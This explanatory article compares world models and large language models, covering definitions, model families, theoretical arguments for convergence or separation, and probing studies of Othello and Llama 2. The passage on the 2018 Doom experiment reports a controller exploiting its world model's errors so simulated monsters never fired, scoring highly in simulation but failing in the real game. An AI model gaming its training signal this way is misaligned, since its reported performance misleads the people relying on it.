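# World models and large language models: whether they are converging, and which tasks each suits

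## World models, language models and what convergence would mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models. A world model is a learned model, now almost always a neural network too, that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. Most world models learn from video and recorded actions, and they were developed in research on robots and game-playing agents. Researchers disagree about whether the two are becoming one technology or will stay complementary, partly because they mean different things by "world model" and "converge".

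### What each model predicts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training runs the network over an enormous number of real documents and adjusts its weights to raise p, the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. (Training reduces the sum of −log p over all the tokens.) To write, the model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. After this initial training, developers train the network further on instructions and on tasks with checkable answers, which is why the definition includes the word "mainly".

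A world model fills a different blank. Write s for the state of an environment, a for an action and s′ for the state that follows. The model learns

p(s′ | s, a)

Many versions also predict a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) name three properties that distinguish a world model from any other predictor. Its output depends on the action, it can take its own output as the next input to produce a rollout (a sequence of future states), and something downstream uses its predictions to make a decision.

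*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, describes "state" as everything true of a scene at one moment, down to each object's position and velocity. No agent sees the state directly. A camera image is only a partial observation, so most world models work with a latent, which is a compressed internal representation that the network computes from what the agent has seen and done so far.

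蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on the rise of world models, opens by asking what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table. In the article's example, a chatbot replies with several hundred characters on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six says that the glass broke. A language model given the words "She pushed the glass off the table and it" will assign most of the probability to continuations such as "fell" and "shattered", because similar sentences in documents tend to continue that way. Mentioning a thick carpet earlier in the text shifts the probabilities.

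A world model starts from a camera frame, or a latent representation of one, showing a glass near the edge of a table. Given the action of a hand pushing ten centimetres to the right, the model predicts a next state in which the glass has moved slightly. It then uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction, without using words at any step. After dozens of steps, the glass has tipped, fallen and hit the floor. If the push is only two centimetres, a good model predicts that the glass stays standing.

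The two formulas are closer than they look. A text that describes a table, then a push, then the result gives a state, an action and a next state in words. A language model that correctly continues the text after the push has therefore made the same prediction in another medium. But the text formula has no separate slot for the action, so actions, objects and unrelated remarks all arrive in one stream of tokens.

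### Families of world model

World models differ most in what they output, and the oldest family outputs latents that are only as detailed as planning requires. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the modern reference point, describes an agent that plays a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, a recurrent network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action, and a controller with 867 parameters steered the car. With access to both networks, the controller averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. Given only the compressed current frame, it averaged 632, and the car wobbled off the track on sharper corners.

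Their better-known experiment used a scenario from the shooter game *Doom* in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely on the world model's rollouts, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game, where it survived about 1,100 time steps against a pass mark of 750. In early runs, the controller had learned to exploit the model's mistakes by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. With randomness in the predictions turned nearly off, one controller scored 2,086 in the dream but 193 in the game, slightly worse than acting at random. A high score inside a world model therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy (the part of a system that turns observations into actions) will work outside it.

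The Dreamer agents applied the idea to *Minecraft*, where digging up a diamond takes a long chain of preparatory steps. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first to collect diamonds from scratch, with no human play to learn from. Its successor, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), also collected diamonds, but it learned only from recorded play. It had no access to the game, so all its trial and error took place in rollouts inside its world model. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model learned mostly from video without action labels and needed only a small amount of labelled video to learn what the controls do. This matters because almost none of the vast amount of video on the internet records anyone's actions.

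A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also predicts latents, but does not have to turn them back into pixels. Its main advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded the company AMI Labs to build world models. The best-known example, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting the latents of hidden regions of a video. This training includes no actions, so V-JEPA 2 meets the strict definition of a world model only after a further stage of training adds them. LeCun argues, as 蒋 reports, that a person imagining the glass hitting the floor does not work out where each shard will land. Danijar Hafner, who leads the Dreamer work, doubts that compressing so severely is better, and points out that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels and still makes its predictions in an abstract space.

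Controllable video models form another family. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos generate the frames a viewer would see, and Genie 3 does so at 24 frames per second while a user steers, according to VentureBeat. Most of these generators use latents internally, so they differ from the Dreamer family more in purpose, which is to produce video, than in mechanism. World Labs classes them as renderers and warns that a city that looks flawless from a drone can fail when someone tries to drive through it. Hafner and colleagues similarly reported in 2025 that controllable video models still had difficulty simulating the precise physics of objects touching each other. In the glass example, such a model would show a convincing fall but might show the glass passing through the table.

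World Labs' Marble belongs to a third family, whose output is an explicit 3D scene. From text, an image or a video, it produces Gaussian splats, which are millions of tiny coloured particles that together look like a solid place, along with collision meshes that a conventional physics engine can use. World Labs' *Research & Insights* page lists a successor, Atlas, released in November 2026. This type of generator fits p(s′ | s, a) awkwardly, because it supplies s (the table and the glass) and, in the simplest arrangement, an ordinary physics engine then computes s′.

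### An old term without an agreed meaning

Most accounts trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and tries out actions on it before taking them. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term to neural network research in 1990. As Zidan and colleagues describe it, his design added a second module to a controller. This module, the world model, learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The 2018 paper revived that design with larger networks. In 2022 LeCun made a world model the centre of his proposal for machines that reason and plan. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a kind of world simulator in 2024, researchers argued over whether that description was accurate.

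Researchers still use "world model" in different senses. World Labs calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI", and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains, in 蒋's article, that it has become a label for whatever present systems lack. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, compares several uses of the term. Nvidia requires the model to generate video, and another group also requires the video to depend on actions. Hafner requires predictions to depend on actions but does not require video, since his models predict latents. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to models of the physical world that handle every perceptual modality, which would exclude nearly everything described so far.

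Another usage defines a world model by a network's internal structure rather than its outputs. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) looks for a structure that mirrors the process that generated the data. Good performance at a task would not prove that such a structure exists. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was using roughly this sense when she told Scientific American, in *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, that a language model "already has a very good world model". Researchers also disagree about how faithful the structure has to be. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist standard, under which the model should match the world as it is, with a pragmatist one, under which it need only capture the differences that matter for the agent's goals. Under the pragmatist standard, a hunting tiger's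 world model can leave out particle physics.

The choice of definition can settle the question of convergence before any evidence is considered. If a world model is an internal structure, a language model may already contain one, and the two technologies may already have converged. If a world model must take in input from every physical sense, a network that reads only text can never be one. The functional definition, p(s′ | s, a), avoids both results and is the closest to Schmidhuber's original. Under it, a language model may have an internal model of a chessboard or a kitchen, but whether it can serve as a world model depends on how well it predicts the next state when given an action.

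### Models between the two poles

Several kinds of system already fall between a text predictor and a state predictor. A multimodal language model takes in images or video as well as text, but usually still outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a multimodal language model and learns from robot data to output movements. The term dates from Google's RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens, so it could move an arm by predicting the next token (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). A world-action model (WAM) predicts future observations and actions together, and usually begins as a video generator.

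| Model | Input | What it learns to predict | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Earlier tokens | Next token | Text |
| Multimodal language model | Text with images or video | Next text token | A language model |
| VLA | Camera images, an instruction | Actions | A multimodal language model |
| WAM | Camera images, an instruction | Future observations and actions | A video generator |
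| World model | State and action | Next state | Video, recorded actions |

Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, put the difference in symbols. With o for the observations so far and ℓ for the instruction, a VLA learns p(a | o, ℓ), and the future appears nowhere in it. A WAM learns p(o′, a | o, ℓ), where o′ stands for the observations to come. By the ordinary rules of probability that joint quantity splits in two:

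p(o′, a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, ℓ) × p(o′ | o, a, ℓ)

The left factor is a VLA's policy, and the right factor is a world model's prediction with the instruction as an added input. Some WAMs reverse the order, first generating a video of the task going well and then inferring which actions would produce it. If the instruction is to slide the glass to the edge without dropping it, a VLA outputs arm movements, while a WAM also outputs a forecast of the glass coming to rest at the edge.

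The categories overlap. GR-1, an early example in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), predicts both actions and future images with a single GPT-type transformer, and some recent WAMs have added modules for reasoning. Kadam and Parsa suggest calling VLAs "understanding-first" and WAMs "dynamics-first", though these labels fit how each began better than how each is developing. Kadam and Parsa expect the strongest systems to need both strengths, which could be combined in more than one way.

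### Merger, composition and substitution

"Convergence" covers at least three different outcomes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Merger, the strong form of convergence, means that one jointly trained network does both jobs. To show it, a developer would need a single set of weights that handles text about as well as a language model of similar size and predicts future states about as well as a dedicated world model. The evidence would be stronger if each kind of training helped the other, so that removing the video made the model worse at text, or removing the text made it worse at prediction. A shared architecture is much weaker evidence, since transformers are now used in both kinds of model, and a shared product name is no evidence at all. Some cases are hard to classify. The robot model π₀ keeps separate weights for its actions, but Kadam and Parsa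 count it as one network because those weights read from the language side at every layer. Some predictions of unity are not about language. World Labs forecasts a "unified world model" that renders scenes, simulates them and plans in them, but does not include writing code among its tasks.

In composition, a language model and a world model remain separate networks but work in one system, passing each other text, images or latents. Kanazawa envisions future systems like this, with the language model as an "interface" and a world model underneath it keeping track of space and time. Good evidence of composition would be a system that performs better than either network alone. In looser forms, the two never run at the same time. For example, GR00T N1, a VLA for humanoid robots, was trained partly on about 300,000 synthetic trajectories from video models, which served as world models during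 training but do not run on the robot. Many WAMs use a language model only to encode the instruction. This is technically composition, but it is little evidence of whether the system needs a language model's other abilities.

Substitution means that one kind of model does a job people thought needed the other. Examples would be a VLA that folds laundry without predicting any future frames, or a language model that forecasts the path of the glass as accurately as a video model. One such success shows only that the other kind wasn't needed for that task. Judging which is better requires a comparison on the same task with similar data and computing power. Robotics papers seldom include one, because researchers usually introduce a new architecture together with new data and a new training recipe.

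All three outcomes can occur at once in different fields. Composition might prevail in self-driving and substitution in household robots, while a merged model might work technically but still cost too much to run in a car.

### The division-of-labour claim

By contrast, a simpler and very common view is that world models suit robots and cars while language models suit code and writing. LeCun gave a version of it in Seoul in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald story, he credited language models with excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information from the real world is not like that. As examples, he said that no robot can do a job without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in some hours of practice. VentureBeat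 makes the same division, assigning abstract knowledge to language models and robotics, self-driving and manufacturing to world models.

The hypothesis that world models suit physical tasks and language models suit code and prose makes two predictions that can fail separately. The first is that systems that predict future states should outperform systems built from language models on physical tasks, and by a wider margin in conditions unlike the training data, where predicting an action's effects should help most. Robots that perform well using vision-language-action models (VLAs) would count against this prediction. The second is that language models should outperform systems built around a world model on code and prose, and should gain little from having a world model added. Evidence against it would include coding agents that improve when they can simulate the effects of a command.

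## Arguments from theory for separation and for merger

Theory could settle much of the question before any experiment if someone proved either that predicting text can never produce a usable model of the physical world or that every sufficiently capable network ends up containing one. Researchers have argued for both claims. Their arguments are not based on measurements of working systems, so the conclusions depend almost entirely on whether the assumptions hold.

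LeCun made the best-known case for separation in a 2022 position paper, and has repeated and extended it in talks and interviews throughout 2026.

### Continuous data and planning by search

In a talk at ETH Zürich in June 2026, LeCun started from a difference between text and video. A language has a finite vocabulary, so a network can output a probability for every possible next word, but no network can do this for every possible next frame of a video. He gave the example of a camera that pans across the lecture room and stops partway. A model could predict that the room has a far wall and perhaps some windows, but nothing in the footage shows what the people in the unseen seats look like or which of those seats are empty.

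Training a network to predict pixels tends to produce blurry images. Suppose a nudged glass is equally likely to fall left or right. A network that minimises its average squared error does best by predicting the mean of the two outcomes, which is a picture of two half-transparent glasses. LeCun said that his own video predictors had this problem ten years ago. His remedy is JEPA, which predicts a latent representation that can leave out unpredictable details.

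The other half of his case is about how a system uses its predictions. In the design from 2022, a perception module estimates the current state s₀, and the system proposes a sequence of actions. The world model f predicts where those actions lead, and a cost function C measures how far the result is from the goal. The system then searches for the cheapest sequence:

minimise C(s_T) over a₁, …, a_T, where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

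Extra cost terms penalize harmful states. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more only by writing more tokens, which LeCun considers a poor way to reason.

The argument about continuous data is strong against naive pixel prediction but much weaker against other methods. A diffusion model does not have to list every possible future, because it draws one sample at a time. LeCun accepts that this prevents blurry predictions, but he argues that generating one attractive video is far easier than representing every plausible one, and he denies that such models understand the world. If he is right, the objection applies to world models such as Genie 3 and Cosmos, so it separates JEPA from other world models more than it separates world models from language models.

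On planning, Dubois (2026) answers in the opinion paper *From Tokens to States* that a language model plans further ahead when it writes out intermediate reasoning, with no change of architecture. LeCun's own alternative is also incomplete. He told the Zürich audience that nobody has shown how to make a machine plan at several levels, as people do. For example, a person in New York who wants to be in Paris tomorrow plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, and works out the walk to the lift only later.

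### Compounding errors

LeCun's most quoted objection to language models is a short piece of arithmetic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace it to a LinkedIn post that he wrote in May 2023. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has a chance of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Halving the error rate raises the chance for 500 tokens to only 8%, and a longer answer soon cancels that gain.

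The formula treats all tokens as equally risky, treats their errors as independent and lets no error be repaired. Arbuzov and colleagues dispute all of this. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these k "key" tokens and for the rest:

P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unequal error rates across tokens don't by themselves make an error-free answer more likely. Suppose a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens and all five expected errors fall on them. Each key token is then wrong 11% of the time, and the chance of an error-free answer falls slightly, to 0.5%. The optimistic result also assumes that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has yet measured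 its three quantities together on one benchmark.

Dependence between errors makes a bigger difference. After one wrong commitment, a language model often writes a run of wrong tokens that are consistent with it. If errors come in runs of ten, a 1% error rate means one run per 1,000 tokens, and about 61% of 500-token answers contain no error. A model can also correct errors by rereading, testing and rewriting its work, as coding agents do when they finish software tasks that run to many thousands of tokens.

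Errors do still accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) divided a language model's total excess error over a passage by its average error per step. Without accumulation, this ratio would grow in proportion to length, but it grew faster. However, accumulation has not imposed the limit that the formula implies. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports LeCun's remark that today's AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter a lot to this argument because one wrong step can ruin a proof or a program.

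World models have the same weakness, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Suppose that every step adds a small error d, and that the dynamics multiply existing errors by a factor L. After T steps the total is

d × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

With L = 1.05, a hundred steps produce an error of about 2,600d. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10d. Earlier errors shrink when a model predicts the path of a glass sliding to a stop in the middle of a table, but grow when the glass is teetering on the edge. Control engineers limit compounding error by carrying out the first part of a plan, observing again and replanning, and LeCun compares his planner to their methods. A language-model agent that runs its code and reads the error message can correct its mistakes in a similar way. Compounding error is therefore a reason to distrust long predictions made without feedback,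 whichever kind of model makes them.

### Counting bytes

LeCun's third argument compares a language model's reading with a child's seeing. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on a recent interview, gives the current version, and the Zürich talk has nearly the same numbers:

- Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes
- A four-year-old's vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

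LeCun said in Zürich that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, but that a child takes in the same amount of data through the eyes in four years. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The numbers are rough. In a debate that The Decoder covered in late 2025, LeCun put the optic nerve's rate at 20 megabytes per second, which would make the child's total ten times larger. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked his calculations and found support for the lower rate, but added that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude smaller.

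The more serious problem with comparing totals is that bytes do not measure information. At two megabytes per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. The sentence "glasses break when you drop them" takes up about thirty bytes but summarizes a great many cases of glasses breaking. LeCun replies that the redundancy of visual data is a benefit, because a network that learns by filling in missing data can learn only from data whose parts predict one another. This is true, but if the structure of the data matters more than its volume, then finding 10¹⁴ bytes in both a child's visual input and a language model's training text shows very little.

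LeCun's example of the teenage learner driver also weakens the byte-count argument. He says self-driving companies have millions of hours of recorded driving and still can't match human reliability by imitating it. Those recordings are sensory data, and they far exceed a child's 16,000 waking hours. By his own account, then, something other than the amount of sensory data explains the gap.

The argument, if it succeeds, applies only to training on text alone. One remedy is to replace the language model. Another is to train it on video as well, which would be a step towards merger. LeCun himself has co-authored a study in which one network was trained on both text and video.

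### Language models as a special case of world models

Dubois attacks the divide at the level of definitions. He describes a world model as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution over starting states. A language model fits this form if the state is the text so far and the only possible action is to append one token:

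T(s, a) = s·a

Here s·a means the text s followed by the token a. Language models are then a restricted kind of world model.

The construction is logically sound, but it proves little because the claim is so far a redefinition. Nobody needs to learn that adding "fell" to "the glass" gives "the glass fell". Dubois concedes that this transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy, which chooses the token. A program that types letters at random would fit the same form. If a world model is a learned p(s′ | s, a), a language model described this way does not qualify, because its transition is not learned.

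It has more substance if the action is instead an event described in words, such as a push to the glass, because the language model's learned probabilities then have to predict the result and can be wrong. Dubois also points to networks whose internal activations track the state of a board game. Both are empirical matters that the formal argument can't settle.

He also claims that a series of small changes leads from next-token prediction to JEPA. A network can learn to predict several tokens at once, then a compressed summary of the coming text, then its own next latent, and finally the latent of a future observation given an outside action. Researchers have built models at every stage. Predicting several tokens at once raised scores on one coding benchmark by 15% and needs only a few extra output layers. Next-latent prediction made a model generate output up to 3.3 times faster.

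Dubois admits that the available training data drops sharply at the final stage of the series. Every stage up to next-latent prediction can use ordinary internet text, of which there are about 10¹³ tokens. The final stage needs recordings of an observation, an action and the next observation, and he estimates that only about 10⁹ samples exist. This is also where a model starts to predict the effects of actions in the physical world, so the shortage interrupts the "continuous path" where the two technologies differ most. The shortage may be less severe than he thinks, since Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 both learned mostly from video without action labels.

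### What a capable agent must have learned

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

The setting is an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Each goal is a chain of sub-goals or a choice between such chains, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten exact steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

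The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Write P for a true probability p(s′ | s, a) and P̂ for the estimate. For n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a push topples the glass half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most 10%. If it can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth, and at depth 101 it is within 0.075. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent this good need not have learned that the event can happen.

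The proof gives the agent dilemmas. In a simplified example, the agent pushes the glass n times and must commit with its first move to one of two goals, either toppling it at most r times or toppling it more than r times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Raising r until the agent switches goals reveals roughly the toppling rate implied by its choices.

The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be perfect even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Uniform competence seems less important in practice. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals. They still recovered a fairly accurate model from these agents, and its average error shrank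 as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, which is closer to a robot's situation.

Both sides can use this theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" shortcut to general agents and that the result favours architectures with an explicit world model. But the theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however its developers built or trained it. A VLA or language model that met the conditions would contain the transition probabilities even if it had never predicted a video frame. The result therefore doesn't require a separate world-model module, video training or a JEPA, and if anything it suggests that substitution is possible.

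"Contain" here means only that an outsider could calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses them to plan. The theorem also does not establish that any existing language model or robot is competent enough to qualify, and it covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result to infer that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. Out-of-distribution tests on robots measure this kind of adaptation.

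### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another argument for convergence is that different kinds of network develop similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that both kinds of model are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

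The usual test starts with a set of captioned pictures. A vision model turns each picture into a latent, and a language model that has never seen an image does the same with each caption. For every item, researchers list the k nearest neighbours according to each model and count how many appear in both lists:

alignment = average of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

The score goes up if a picture of a glass on a table lies close to pictures of cups on shelves and its caption lies close to the captions of those pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons the score should rise with scale. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer representations available to them. Another is that a bigger network is more likely to find a representation that others share.

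Critics doubt that the trend is as general as it looks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better performance goes with greater similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks also offer more room for chance resemblances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a different similarity measure and found that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity evidently comes from shared architecture. The limited agreement among the trained models was mostly in how they processed the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

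The word "Platonic" implies more than shared structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes four claims: that different models share some structure, that the sharing is growing, that the shared structure is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Similarity scores are direct evidence about only the first two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that two models might agree because both track reality or because both track something that tends to accompany it, and a correlation between the models doesn't show which explanation is right.

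The newest results restore support for the weaker claim. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in recent language models as long as the captions are clean and informative. Some text-only and image-only models align with each other better than models trained to match pictures with text do. A language model and a vision model are still much less alike than two vision models.

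*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves convergence for one class of model. If JEPAs train separately on different kinds of data, each on pairs of observations of the same scene, their latents are the same except for a single rotation. The paper also shows that next-token prediction is a JEPA with poorly chosen pairs, namely parts of one document. In the experiments, well-chosen pairs reached the same alignment with 42 times fewer training samples, and a text JEPA with 109 million parameters aligned with vision models better than language models with up to 72 billion parameters did.

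This complicates both camps' arguments. It supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about the world, but the efficient alternative also learned from text. So the weakness, at least for this purpose, was in the training objective rather than in the use of text.

None of these measurements involves an action. Two models can both match a picture of a teetering glass to a caption about it, even if neither can predict whether the glass will fall. The case for merger would therefore need evidence about prediction. Alignment does make combining separate models more practical, since a simple rotation might translate one model's latents into another's.

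### Where researchers stand

LeCun's position in 2026 is less absolute than the headlines about it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July that language models are useful but no route to real intelligence. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October that they capture the knowledge in text, images and even video well, but have no reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. He has called VLAs "doomed", according to a profile published with the Zürich talk. However, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that two days after the Seoul remarks, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's own company, proposed a form of composition in which factory robots would combine a world model with a VLA.

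Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a debate with LeCun in late 2025. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complex results. The Decoder reports that he cited models solving Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and said he saw no sign of progress levelling off. His examples were mathematical, so they don't answer LeCun's point about the physical world.

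Others want world models but doubt that they will be enough. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says that nobody designed language models for jobs like folding clothes. But he also thinks that scaling up world models is unlikely to reproduce human understanding, which includes layers of causal explanation and models of other people's minds. He thinks people have many world models and switch between them according to the task. Mitchell expects real benefits from world models, but says that current systems also lack metacognition, meaning knowledge of what they do and don't know. Hafner is more hopeful, and considers a system that can represent the rules of the world very close to general intelligence. He says it must first learn to predict over long periods without simulating every instant.

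A 2025 Quanta Magazine article lists Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LeCun as prominent researchers who believe world models are essential to truly intelligent AI. That belief is consistent with both merger and composition. The main evidence of Fei-Fei Li's commitment to world models is World Labs, the company she founded in 2024. Kanazawa comes closest to predicting an architecture, with the idea of a language model as an interface, and told Scientific American that general intelligence will be impossible until a system can take in a continuous stream of input and update its understanding as it goes.

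These opinions deserve only modest weight. They come from a few well-known people who were not chosen to represent the field, and several lead organisations with a stake in the approach they recommend. Most were also discussing what human-level intelligence requires, and researchers who agree on that can still disagree about whether world models and language models will merge. The gaps they admit are more informative than their forecasts. LeCun calls planning at several levels unsolved, and Randall Balestriero, who has worked with him on JEPA, says the biggest unknown is whether the abstract information these models keep is the information a planner needs.

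## Probing language models for an internal model of the world

Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider could work out a model of the environment from a capable agent's choices. Probing is a way to look for such a model inside a language model's network. As the network processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. If the network keeps track of a situation, some pattern in its activations should change when the situation does. Most of this research concerns the structural sense of "world model". Experiments that use a language model as a text simulator are closer to the functional sense, p(s′ | s, a).

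### Reading an Othello board from a network

To build a probe, researchers pick a fact they can check, such as whether a certain square on a board is empty. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations x at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the fact from x alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights W and turns the result into probabilities:

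p = softmax(Wx)

The network does not change during this training. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. Researchers test this with an intervention. They alter the activations until the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its output changes to match.

The standard example is Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, with no board or rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a version trained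 without the quarter of the game tree that opens at C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Without that comparison, the low error could have meant that the more flexible probe was working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

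For the intervention, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the analogy of someone who calls out legal moves and is found to keep a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches the game. The intervention is like moving one of those seeds and finding that the calls change.

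The linear probes had failed because they classified each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%, and adding a single vector to the activations was enough to change how the model represented a square. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the representation being tested.

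Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

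In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. The seven models had learned similar features.

Othello fits the definition of a world model unusually well, since the moves are actions and the board is a state that each move changes. It is also a very easy world to learn, because it has only 64 squares and fixed rules, nothing is hidden or random, and millions of training games can cover it.

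### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of about 40,000 places into Meta's Llama 2, a family of ordinary language models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places within New York City. A similar probe for the year historical figures died scored 0.84.

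A probe could score well here even if the network contained no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates during training. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by withholding whole countries from the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe placed the withheld countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong positions. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

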